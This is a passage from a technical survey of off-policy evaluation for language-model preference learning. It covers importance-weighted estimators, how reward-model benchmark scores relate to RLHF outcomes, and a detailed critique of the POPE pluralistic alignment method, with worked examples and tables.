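| --- | --- | --- |
| Every group prefers the logged responses | Logged pairs first, then fresh ones | This order worked best for Zephyr; repeat the test before the second round |
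| Every group prefers the fresh responses | Fresh pairs | Llama-3 gained more from them in both rounds |
| Groups prefer different sources | Both, with judgments linked to people | A pooled test can hide the smaller group's preference |
| Logged winners are good, but fresh judgments are expensive | Logged pairs, with about 10% fresh data | Check each group's results and factual accuracy |
| Only logged pairs are available | Logged pairs, trying both DPO and WPO | WPO helped Gemma and hurt Llama-3, and it can change the ranking |
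| The team plans several fresh rounds | Fresh pairs, plus responses from other sources | Track how often each group's favourite kinds of response appear |
| Both sources lack a kind of response that some people may want | New responses written for the purpose | Reweighting can't supply judgments that nobody made |

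## Estimating a new model's performance from old logs

After training, a team wants to know how people would judge the new model's responses. Collecting new judgments costs money, so the team may reuse the log instead, either by testing the model on the logged responses or by reweighting the logged judgments to match what the model would write. Reweighting gives the right answer on average if the team meets some strict conditions. But the less the new model resembles the logging policy, the fewer useful judgments the log contains, and small groups are the first to have too few.

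### Scoring fixed responses

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a loss between 0 and $L$, such as 1 if a person disapproves of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and 0 if they approve. Razeghi compares the average loss on the model's own responses with the average loss on a fixed set:

$$R_{\mathrm{own}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\mathrm{log}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)],$$

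where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The error of scoring fixed responses is the difference between the two. Since $R_{\mathrm{log}}$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, it would give every new model the same score. Benchmarks of fixed responses therefore usually have the model rank them, which tests whether it can recognise a good response but not how often it writes one.

Razeghi proves that

$$|R_{\mathrm{own}}(\pi) - R_{\mathrm{log}}| \le 2L\,\mathrm{TV}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |\pi(y\mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x)|\Big].$$

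The total-variation distance TV is the amount of probability we would have to move between responses to turn one policy into the other. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no responses in common. If losses are between 0 and $L$, moving probability from one response to another changes the average loss by at most $L$ times the amount moved, so the error is at most $L\,\mathrm{TV}$ and the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The factor is needed only if losses can range from $-L$ to $L$, as in Razeghi's worst-case result.

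Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and that group 1 makes up 70% of the population and group 2 the other 30%.

| Response | Logging probability | Target probability | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The total-variation distance is 0.6. Razeghi's bound allows an error of up to 1.2, which is uninformative because approval can't change by more than 1. The tighter bound allows an error of up to 0.6. Average approval actually falls by 0.155, from 0.648 under the logging policy to 0.493 under the target policy. Approval falls from 0.805 to 0.43 in group 1 and rises from 0.28 to 0.64 in group 2, and these changes partly cancel out in the average. A team with an anonymous log could see only the fall in the average and might reject a model that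 more than doubles approval in group 2.

Averaging over prompts can hide large errors too. If the two policies agree on 95% of prompts and differ by 0.6 on the rest, the bound on the average error is 0.03. But the remaining 5% could be the prompts on which a minority wants something different, and the error there could be as large as 0.6.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Instead of accepting this error, a team can try to correct it. Let $v$ be 1 if a person approves of a response and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar v(x,y)$ be the average approval of response $y$. For a single prompt, the target policy's approval is

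$$V(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\bar v(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x)}\,\bar v(x,y).$$

The second sum is an average over logged responses, with each approval multiplied by an importance weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{log}}$. Replacing that average with the mean over $n$ records gives the inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate,

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i v_i.$$

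In the example, the weights for X, Y and Z are 0.25, 2 and 10. A log of 1,000 records has about 800 of X with 552 approvals, 150 of Y with 75, and 50 of Z with 20 or 21. Multiplying each approval count by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.493, the correct average.

This works only if the team knows the logging probabilities. If the logging policy gave Z 5% of the time but the team believes it was 4%, Z's weight rises from 10 to 12.5 and the estimate for group 2 rises from 0.64 to 0.75.

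The model that produced the log must also be able to give every response that the target policy can give. In the earlier career-advice example, IPS would leave out the half of model B's responses that never appear in model A's log, which amounts to assuming that nobody would approve of them. The average weight should be close to 1, so a value of about 0.5, as in this example, would give some warning of the problem.

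Finally, the weights correct for how often each response appears but not for who judged it. In PRISM's later turns, each participant judged only the model they had rated highest, so reweighting those turns can't show what participants who preferred other models would think of it.

### How much information remains

If every judgment has the same variance, a weighted average of $n$ judgments is as precise as an unweighted average of

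$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

judgments. This is the effective sample size. For the 1,000 records above, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,650, so the effective sample size is about 177. Group 2 supplies 300 of the records, and its effective sample size is about 53.

Only about 15 of group 2's records are judgments of Z, but they account for 70% of the group's estimated approval. The standard error of that estimate is 0.12, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.88. With 300 fresh judgments of the target policy's own responses, the standard error would be 0.028.

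The effective sample size can overstate how much information the team has if the log happens to miss the response the team most needs. A log of 20 records has a 36% chance of containing no Z. If it contains 17 judgments of X and 3 of Y, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 8, although we would expect 3.5 for a log of that size.

### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Much of the error in IPS comes from chance variation in how often heavily weighted responses appear. Self-normalised IPS reduces it by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

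$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose group 2's records happen to contain 20 judgments of Z instead of 15, with 45 of Y and 235 of X. Ordinary IPS then estimates approval at 0.79, while the self-normalised version gives 0.68, much closer to the true 0.64. Self-normalised estimates also always lie between 0 and 1, while ordinary IPS estimates may not, but they have a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. If the log lacks a kind of response, self-normalising amounts to assuming that people would like the missing responses as much as the others, which may be as wrong as assuming that nobody would like them.

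A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses the log to correct them. If $\hat v(x,y)$ is the predicted approval, then

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat v(x_i,y) + w_i\big(v_i - \hat v(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the approval the model predicts for the target policy. When there are too many possible responses to add up, the team can sample some from the target policy and average the model's predictions for them, which requires no new judgments. The second term is the model's weighted error on the logged responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the logging probabilities are right.

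For instance, suppose a model predicts group 2's approval correctly for X and Y but predicts 0.6 for Z instead of the correct 0.9. Its estimate for the target policy is $0.2\times0.2 + 0.3\times0.5 + 0.5\times0.6 = 0.49$. In the log, Z appears 5% of the time with a weight of 10 and an average error of 0.3. Multiplying these gives a correction of 0.15, which raises the estimate to 0.64. If Z could never appear in the log, the estimate would stay at 0.49.

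Both methods roughly halve the standard error for group 2, but fresh judgments are still more precise.

| Estimate of group 2's approval | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| IPS, 300 logged judgments | 0.121 |
| Doubly robust, with the wrong prediction for Z | 0.059 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.057 |
| Doubly robust, with perfect predictions | 0.045 |
| 300 fresh judgments | 0.028 |

### Estimates from rankings

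Bhargava and colleagues adapt these methods to logs of ranked responses. For each prompt, the logging policy draws $K$ different responses one after another, and a person ranks them by preference. A policy's value is the probability that the first response it draws is the person's favourite on the list.

Ordinary IPS weights each list by its probability in that exact order. Suppose that a list has two of the responses in the example. The weight is 0.63 for X followed by Z and 4.75 for Z followed by X, although the person sees the same two texts. Bhargava and colleagues assume that the order of presentation doesn't affect the person's choice, so they can ignore it. Their estimator, SetIPS, is

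$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SetIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\nu(S_i)}{\nu_{\mathrm{log}}(S_i)}\;P_\pi(a_i^* \text{ comes first} \mid S_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of responses on the list, $\nu$ and $\nu_{\mathrm{log}}$ are its probabilities under the two policies, and $a_i^*$ is the person's favourite. The set containing X and Z has a weight of 1.34 in either order. If the person prefers Z, ordinary IPS counts the record as 4.75 when Z came first and as 0 when X did. SetIPS counts it as 0.83 both times, which reduces the variance. If people rank every possible response, all the set weights are 1.

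The paper calculates the last factor as $\pi(a_i^*)$ divided by the total probability of the responses in $S_i$. This is correct only when the list contains every possible response. For the set containing X and Z, the formula gives Z a 71% chance of coming first, but the paper's sampling procedure puts Z first in 62% of such lists. The proof that SetIPS is correct on average therefore fails for shorter lists unless the estimator uses the right probability.

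In synthetic tests with seven possible responses, a doubly robust version of SetIPS was among the most accurate methods. Ordinary IPS did worst when people ranked all seven, because there are 5,040 possible orders. Bhargava and colleagues also used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset in which each prompt has seven responses from popular language models. On these prompts, SetIPS was the most accurate method for lists of three or more, and ordinary IPS was the least accurate for lists of any length. The researchers treated Phi-3 as the logging policy, although it had not written the responses, and calculated its probabilities for the seven existing texts. The test therefore did not cover cases where logging probabilities are unknown or responses are missing.

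Their measure of value is also a poor guide to how good the responses are, because it compares each response only with others from the same policy. A policy that lists two bad responses scores well if it puts the less bad one first. The measure also doesn't show which people a policy serves unless the team computes it separately for each group.

### Why long responses break the method

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is the product of the tokens' probability ratios. If the target policy gives each token a probability 1.05 times as high as the logging policy did, a 200-token response has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. In a log of 1,000 responses, one such response could have more weight than all the others combined.

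The effective sample size shrinks just as quickly. Suppose that at every step the logging policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the target policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each token multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per token. With 1,000 records, the effective sample size is about 456 for 20-token responses but only 0.4 for 200-token responses, which is less than a single fresh judgment. A typical 200-token response has a weight of only 0.017, and very rare responses with huge weights bring the average up to 1. Most logs contain none of those rare responses, so the effective sample size computed from a log will usually be too high.

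Small errors in the probabilities also multiply. If a team recomputes the logging probabilities and each token's probability is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token response is off by a factor of about 7.

### Clipping and length normalisation

Clipping limits the damage by replacing every weight above some maximum $c$ with $c$. In the X, Y, Z example, clipping at 5 halves the weight of Z, which raises the effective sample size from 177 to about 296 but leaves half of Z's contribution out of the estimate. This lowers the estimate by 0.225 for group 2 and by only 0.05 for group 1, because group 2 likes Z much more. In general, clipping reduces the weight of responses that the new model gives much more often than the old one did. If the team trained the new model to serve a neglected group, these may be the responses that the group wanted.

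Length normalisation takes the $n$th root of the weight of an $n$-token response, which gives the geometric average of its token ratios. The weight of 17,000 becomes 1.05. *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses length-normalised probabilities in an estimator that rewards both usefulness and diversity. Length-normalised weights are stable, but they no longer convert the logging policy's average into the target policy's. If X, Y and Z each have 200 tokens, their weights become 0.993, 1.003 and 1.012, and the estimate stays close to the logging policy's own approval.

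The table shows what each method would estimate with unlimited data.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True approval, logging policy | 0.805 | 0.280 | 0.648 |
| True approval, target policy | 0.430 | 0.640 | 0.493 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.391 |
| Clipped at 5, then self-normalised | 0.507 | 0.553 | 0.521 |
| Length-normalised | 0.800 | 0.280 | 0.644 |

With length normalisation, the effective sample size is almost 1,000, so the estimate looks very precise but misses nearly all of group 2's gain. The bias also depends on response length. If the target policy is ten times as likely as the logging policy to give a response, the normalised weight is 1.26 for a 10-token response and 1.01 for a 200-token one.

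Weighting kinds of response is often more practical than weighting exact texts. The team samples responses from the new model, sorts them and the logged ones into kinds, and weights each kind by its share of the new responses divided by its share of the log. This needs no token probabilities, and length doesn't inflate the weights. But it assumes people like a given kind of response equally whichever model wrote it. If the new model writes a kind of response more clearly than the old one did, the estimate will be too low.

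### Reward-model benchmarks as off-policy tests

Teams also rely on stored responses when they choose a reward model. A reward-model benchmark measures how often the reward model gives the best of several stored responses the highest score. During RLHF, however, a reward model scores only responses from the policy being trained, so its accuracy on other models' responses may be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, an early benchmark, tended to produce worse policies.

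*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good response and three bad ones. Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling, in which a fixed policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table leaves out three weak reward models that they deliberately trained on reversed preferences.

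| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu models, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced the three worst policies. Across all 14 reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was about −0.7. Among the nine matching Tulu models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to training. Other reward-model benchmarks showed the same pattern.

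Malik and colleagues call the Llama-based reward models "off-policy" because they have a different origin from the policy, although Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both derive from the same Llama base model. These reward models were the best at picking among Tulu's own responses in best-of-16 sampling. They could evidently judge the policy's initial responses, so the problem may arise later, when PPO moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the finished reward model.

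*R-Align* (2026) describes a similar failure with two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable benchmark scores, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train Qwen3-8B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policy, which fits the earlier finding, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

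Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy can be a poor guide even when the origins match. In their simplified model of training, a response's score in the policy rises at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose that a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%, and that their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The mediocre response's score then rises 26 times as fast as the excellent one's, and training can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this, so its mistake helps. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as those about responses that the policy almost never gives. How much an error matters therefore depends on the policy, which a fixed benchmark can't take into account.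 The analysis also assumes one true reward for everyone. If a minority prefers the "mediocre" response, the helpful mistake takes away what that minority wanted.

Shang and colleagues tested a measure that takes the policy into account by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM, which was not among the 13, stood in for the true reward. Their measure doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help, but this was a weak test because the weights were length-normalised. If one 200-token response is ten billion times as likely as another, its normalised probability is only 12% higher.

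*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers preferences that vary between users. In each of its 2,830 pairs, one response meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models on this benchmark and on two earlier personalised ones, then compared the rankings with the results of training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The rank correlation was 0.03 for a benchmark based on Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare models), 0.14 for one based on PRISM, and 0.37 for their own. With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so none of these figures shows that a benchmark predicts training results. Their benchmark also had an advantage, because the language model that judged the trained policies used the same descriptions of users' needs that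 they had used to build their pairs.

The six reward models received no information about the user, yet most of them chose the right response 60% to 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what most people like. A reward model that can't tell users apart can therefore score well on a benchmark with few pairs where users prefer opposite responses.

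## Pluralistic Off-Policy Evaluation: a method that rewards usefulness and diversity

Even an accurate estimate of average approval can be high for a model that gives everyone the same popular answer. Huang and colleagues therefore add a reward for diversity to the off-policy estimate in their method, Pluralistic Off-Policy Evaluation (POPE). They use the combined quantity both to score a model and to train it.

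Their claim that POPE is the first offline framework for pluralistic evaluation and alignment is true only in a narrow sense. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward for each of several parties from offline feedback and then choose one policy for all of them. That method requires knowing which party each judgment came from, whereas POPE requires only vote totals.

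### How the method works

Each record in the log has a prompt $x$ and a set $S$ of $K$ responses, such as a product and $K$ reviews of it. POPE then takes four steps:

1. It converts the votes for each response $a_i$ into a usefulness score $\eta_i$.
2. It adds a diversity bonus of $-\log\pi(a_i\mid x)$, which is larger for responses that the target policy $\pi$ rarely gives.
3. It multiplies the result by an importance weight, so that an average over logged responses stands in for an average over the target policy's own.
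4. It changes the model's parameters by gradient ascent to raise the estimate.

The version that Huang and colleagues use for training is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t,i} w_{ti}\,\big(\eta_{ti} - \log\pi(a_{ti}\mid x_t)\big),$$

where $t$ numbers the $n$ records, $i$ numbers the responses in each, and $w_{ti}$ is the importance weight $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{log}}$ of a response. The bonus promotes diversity because its average over the policy's own responses is the policy's entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and $\log m$ for one that chooses equally among $m$ responses.

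With correct probabilities and unlimited data, the objective for one prompt is average usefulness plus entropy. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\eta(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\eta(y')}}.$$

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives every response equally often. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the response that omits the grant gets 80% of the votes and the one that mentions it gets 20%. If usefulness is the share of votes, the best policy mentions the grant 35% of the time. If the team scores the same votes as 8 and 2 out of 10, the best policy mentions it only 0.2% of the time. The policy would match the 80/20 split exactly only if usefulness were the logarithm of the vote share. How well POPE serves the minority therefore depends on how the team scales the votes.

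The paper's definition of the diversity reward has the opposite sign from the estimator. Taken literally, it would reward a policy for always giving the same response. The estimator and the proof both use $-\log\pi$, so the definition is probably a misprint.

### Likelihoods that are not probabilities

These formulas require $\pi(a\mid x)$ to be the probability of the whole response, but Huang and colleagues use a length-normalised likelihood, the geometric average of the response's token probabilities. Suppose a model writes three tokens and chooses each from two equally likely options. Each of the eight possible responses has a probability of 1/8 but a length-normalised likelihood of 1/2, so the likelihoods add up to 4 rather than 1. The average negative logarithm of length-normalised likelihoods is therefore not the policy's entropy, and their ratios are not importance weights.

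*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) shows that such a ratio measures the relative change in perplexity instead. GSPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the same normalisation, and its ratio equals the old model's perplexity on the response divided by the new model's. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the token probabilities, so it is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability. A response with a perplexity of 10 under the logging policy and 8 under the target policy gets a weight of 1.25, whether it has 20 tokens or 200. Its true importance weight would be about 87 at 20 tokens and more than $10^{19}$ at 200. *ReSPO* (2026) makes the same objection to GSPO.

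According to *VESPO* (2026), weighting responses of length $T$ in this way is equivalent to sampling from a distribution proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x)^{1-1/T}\;\pi(y\mid x)^{1/T}.$$

For a 100-token review, the target policy's exponent is only 0.01, so the estimate mostly reflects the logged data. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the normalised ratio as biased, despite its lower variance.

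Normalisation also keeps the diversity bonus from overwhelming the votes. If each token of a 100-token review has a probability of 0.1, the bonus is 230 with the review's true probability and 2.3 with the normalised likelihood. A usefulness score between 0 and 1 would hardly affect a total that includes a bonus of 230.

The denominator is another problem, because Huang and colleagues don't explain where they get $\pi_{\mathrm{log}}$ for reviews that people wrote. They state that they built the target policy on GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, but they report results for Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-3.5. POPE follows the setup of *OCEAN*, in which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT2-Medium on paths through a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and put its probabilities in the denominator of some of their weights. GPT2-Medium may have had the same role in POPE.

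### The weight of a whole set

POPE first defines a weight for the whole set, $\pi(S\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(S\mid x)$. As in SetIPS, this weight is 1 when the set contains every response that counts as possible, because each policy then produces that set with certainty. In POPE, the possible responses are the ones logged for the prompt. When the set contains all of them, the usefulness part of the estimate is the same for every model, and models can differ only in their diversity bonuses.

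The appendix replaces the set weight with the product of the individual weights, which can give a different answer. The set weight assumes that the policy draws responses without repeats, while the product assumes independent draws, which can repeat. Suppose the log has two responses, which the logging policy gives half the time each and the target policy gives 80% and 20% of the time. The set of both has a weight of 1, but the product is $1.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$.

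### A lower bound that is an equality

The abstract claims a lower bound on the estimator's variance, but the theorem gives a lower bound on its value, which is unrelated. A lower bound on variance would limit how precise the estimate could be, yet the variance would be zero if every weighted reward in the log were identical. The wording may come from OCEAN, which shares five authors with POPE and also claims a lower bound on variance. Wu and colleagues base that claim on an inequality that limits how large the variance can be, so their argument supports an upper bound instead.

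POPE's theorem concerns the step from the set's weight to separate weights. Let $w_i$ be the weight of response $i$ and $r_i = \eta_i - \log\pi(a_i\mid x)$ its reward. The appendix assumes independent draws and claims that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j=1}^{K} w_j\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\Big] \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[w_i r_i].$$

With proper probabilities, the two sides are equal. If the logging policy can give every response that the target policy gives, the average weight is $\mathbb{E}[w_j] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y)\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y) = 1$. Independence then lets us separate the factors:

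$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_j w_j \sum_i r_i\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i r_i]\prod_{j\ne i}\mathbb{E}[w_j] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i r_i].$$

The appendix also states the inequality for the estimate from a particular log, but this version can be false. For example, if a record has two responses, each with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the left side is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ and the right side is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

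Length normalisation can reverse the inequality. When all responses have the same length, the average normalised weight can't exceed 1, and it is below 1 unless the two policies give every response the same probability. If the average is 0.9 and each set has five responses, the left side is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the right side. POPE's claimed lower bound is then higher than the quantity it is supposed to bound.

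Separate weights are still a sensible choice because they greatly reduce the variance, a benefit the theorem doesn't cover. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model* (2022) describes a similar estimator for ranked lists, which gives each item its own weight and is correct on average when people respond to items independently. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, the average squared weight was 5.65. For sets of five independent responses, the average square of the product of the five weights is $5.65^5$, or about 5,760. A log of 10,000 such sets has an effective sample size of fewer than 2 sets with the product, compared with about 8,850 individual responses with separate weights.

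This works because POPE's reward is a sum over responses, but that also means the reward can't detect repetition within a set. Five copies of one review get the same diversity bonus as five different reviews that each have the same probability. A measure that detects repetition, such as whether a set contains more than one point of view, would not be a sum over responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) warns that estimators with only separate weights can have uncontrolled bias when the reward is not a sum.

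For example, suppose a logging policy argues for a proposal 90% of the time and against it 10% of the time, while the target policy does each half the time. We draw two responses and score 1 if they include both views. The true average for the target policy is 0.5. Multiplying the weights gives this value, but the standard estimator with separate weights gives 0.82.

### What the training rule rewards

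Let $p$ be the length-normalised likelihood of a logged response under the model in training, and $p_{\mathrm{log}}$ its value under the logging policy. If we use these values throughout the training formula, the response contributes

$$\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{log}}}\,\big(\eta - \log p\big).$$

This increases with $p$ until $p = e^{\eta-1}$. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1, training raises the average token probability of even a response with no votes until it reaches 0.37. The limit is 0.61 for a response with a usefulness of 0.5, and 1 for a response with a usefulness of 1.

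The votes have only a moderate effect on how strongly training raises a response's probability. If both policies start with an average token probability of 0.1, the gradient with respect to $\log p$ is 1.3 for a response with no usefulness and 2.3 for the most useful one. Early training would therefore resemble imitation of all the logged responses, with more emphasis on the popular ones.

The code may use a different scale from this formula. The published estimates for untrained models range from 0.35 to 0.58, but under the formula, a single response with a weight of 1 and an average token probability of 0.1 would contribute at least 2.3.

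### The controlled test

For their first experiment, Huang and colleagues took 500 prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca-GPT4, each asking for a description. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each prompt, in academic, conversational, bullet-point, poetic and humorous styles. These served as references for what a pluralistic model should produce. The researchers then compared the untrained model, supervised fine-tuning on the most popular response, DPO on the most and least popular responses, and POPE.

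| Method | Vote-weighted similarity | Coverage | "Distributional alignment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.659 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.658 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| DPO | 0.653 | 0.469 | 0.545 |
| POPE | 0.684 | 0.551 | 0.576 |

Coverage is the share of references for which the model wrote at least one response with a similarity above 0.8. Because similarity is computed from embeddings and the references differ mainly in style, coverage doesn't show whether POPE presents more opinions. But it is the most relevant of the three measures, and POPE raised it while both ordinary training methods reduced it.

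The four coverage scores equal 74, 66, 69 and 81 out of 147, which suggests that the test had about 49 prompts with three references each. If so, POPE covered only seven more references than the untrained model. Huang and colleagues report that the improvement is significant at the 5% level. A simple paired test on these counts would reach that level only if POPE missed at most one reference that the untrained model had covered.

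The baselines also make it hard to tell why POPE did better. Supervised fine-tuning was trained on one response per prompt and DPO on two, while POPE can learn from all of them. Supervised fine-tuning on every reference might also have raised coverage, without importance weights or an entropy term. Since POPE's training rule raises the probability of every logged response, comparing POPE with that baseline would test whether the rest of the method helps.

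The first column, which Huang and colleagues call the PL-Score, is the average similarity between the model's responses and the references, weighted by votes. The name refers to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, but the score doesn't use Plackett-Luce ranking probabilities. A model can maximise the score by repeating one response that resembles the weighted average of the references. The researchers don't mention votes when they describe how they built this dataset, so it is unclear what the weights were.

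POPE's "distributional alignment" measure adds up the model's similarity to each reference, converts the totals into probabilities and calculates their entropy, scaled so that the maximum is 1. It doesn't compare the model with a population. Lecture slides from Stanford list a target distribution, such as the answers of many annotators, as a requirement for evaluating distributional pluralism, but POPE's measure has none.

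In the earlier poll about banning cars, the residents split 55/35/10. A model that matched this split exactly would have a scaled entropy of 0.84, while one that gave each view a third of the time would score 1. A model could also score 1 with irrelevant responses, if they were equally unlike every reference.

In another test, GPT-4o compared sets of 50 responses from different methods. It chose POPE's more often than those from DPO or supervised fine-tuning, with many ties. The paper describes the references given to GPT-4o for judging as human-written, although GPT-4o had written the references for this dataset.

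### The review experiments

Huang and colleagues next trained Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-3.5 on Reddit film data. They tested the models on Reddit and on Amazon reviews of films, music and video games, using the following measures:

- Helpfulness is the similarity between a model's response and people's replies, weighted by votes.
- Relevance is the similarity between the response and the prompt, so a response that merely repeated the prompt would get full marks.
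- Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs that are different from each other.
- Estimated value is $\hat V$, the quantity that POPE trains the model to increase.

Each cell below gives the untrained model's score and then POPE's.

| Model and test data | Helpfulness | Relevance | Distinct-2 | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, Amazon Movies | 29.17 / 25.54 | 57.71 / 48.38 | 43.16 / 43.85 | 0.3569 / 0.4008 |
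| Llama 3, Reddit | 23.77 / 23.19 | 55.57 / 58.32 | 35.43 / 36.55 | 0.4171 / 0.8513 |
| Llama 3, Amazon Music | 36.86 / 33.78 | 66.28 / 60.81 | 32.37 / 34.27 | 0.4144 / 0.4321 |
| Llama 3, Amazon Video Games | 34.92 / 32.45 | 65.76 / 59.61 | 29.77 / 31.22 | 0.3945 / 0.4219 |
| Qwen3, Amazon Movies | 26.71 / 28.74 | 49.44 / 50.21 | 32.47 / 39.05 | 0.3528 / 0.3778 |
| Qwen3, Reddit | 25.42 / 25.10 | 63.04 / 69.47 | 28.52 / 34.22 | 0.4218 / 0.5916 |
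| Qwen3, Amazon Music | 32.49 / 34.21 | 58.87 / 60.89 | 26.81 / 31.97 | 0.4248 / 0.4175 |
| Qwen3, Amazon Video Games | 29.58 / 31.57 | 55.59 / 58.39 | 24.06 / 28.43 | 0.4029 / 0.4117 |
| Phi-3.5, Amazon Movies | 25.89 / 29.52 | 59.04 / 67.49 | 45.47 / 55.23 | 0.4682 / 0.5631 |
| Phi-3.5, Reddit | 23.10 / 24.83 | 60.36 / 60.26 | 37.96 / 40.74 | 0.5847 / 0.8667 |
| Phi-3.5, Amazon Music | 38.92 / 41.51 | 73.16 / 78.57 | 39.81 / 46.89 | 0.4311 / 0.5398 |
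| Phi-3.5, Amazon Video Games | 35.40 / 38.27 | 70.70 / 76.91 | 36.01 / 43.33 | 0.4189 / 0.5657 |

Distinct-2 rose in all 12 cases, so POPE makes the models' wording more varied. Helpfulness rose by 1.7 to 3.6 points on every dataset for Phi-3.5 but fell on every dataset for Llama 3.

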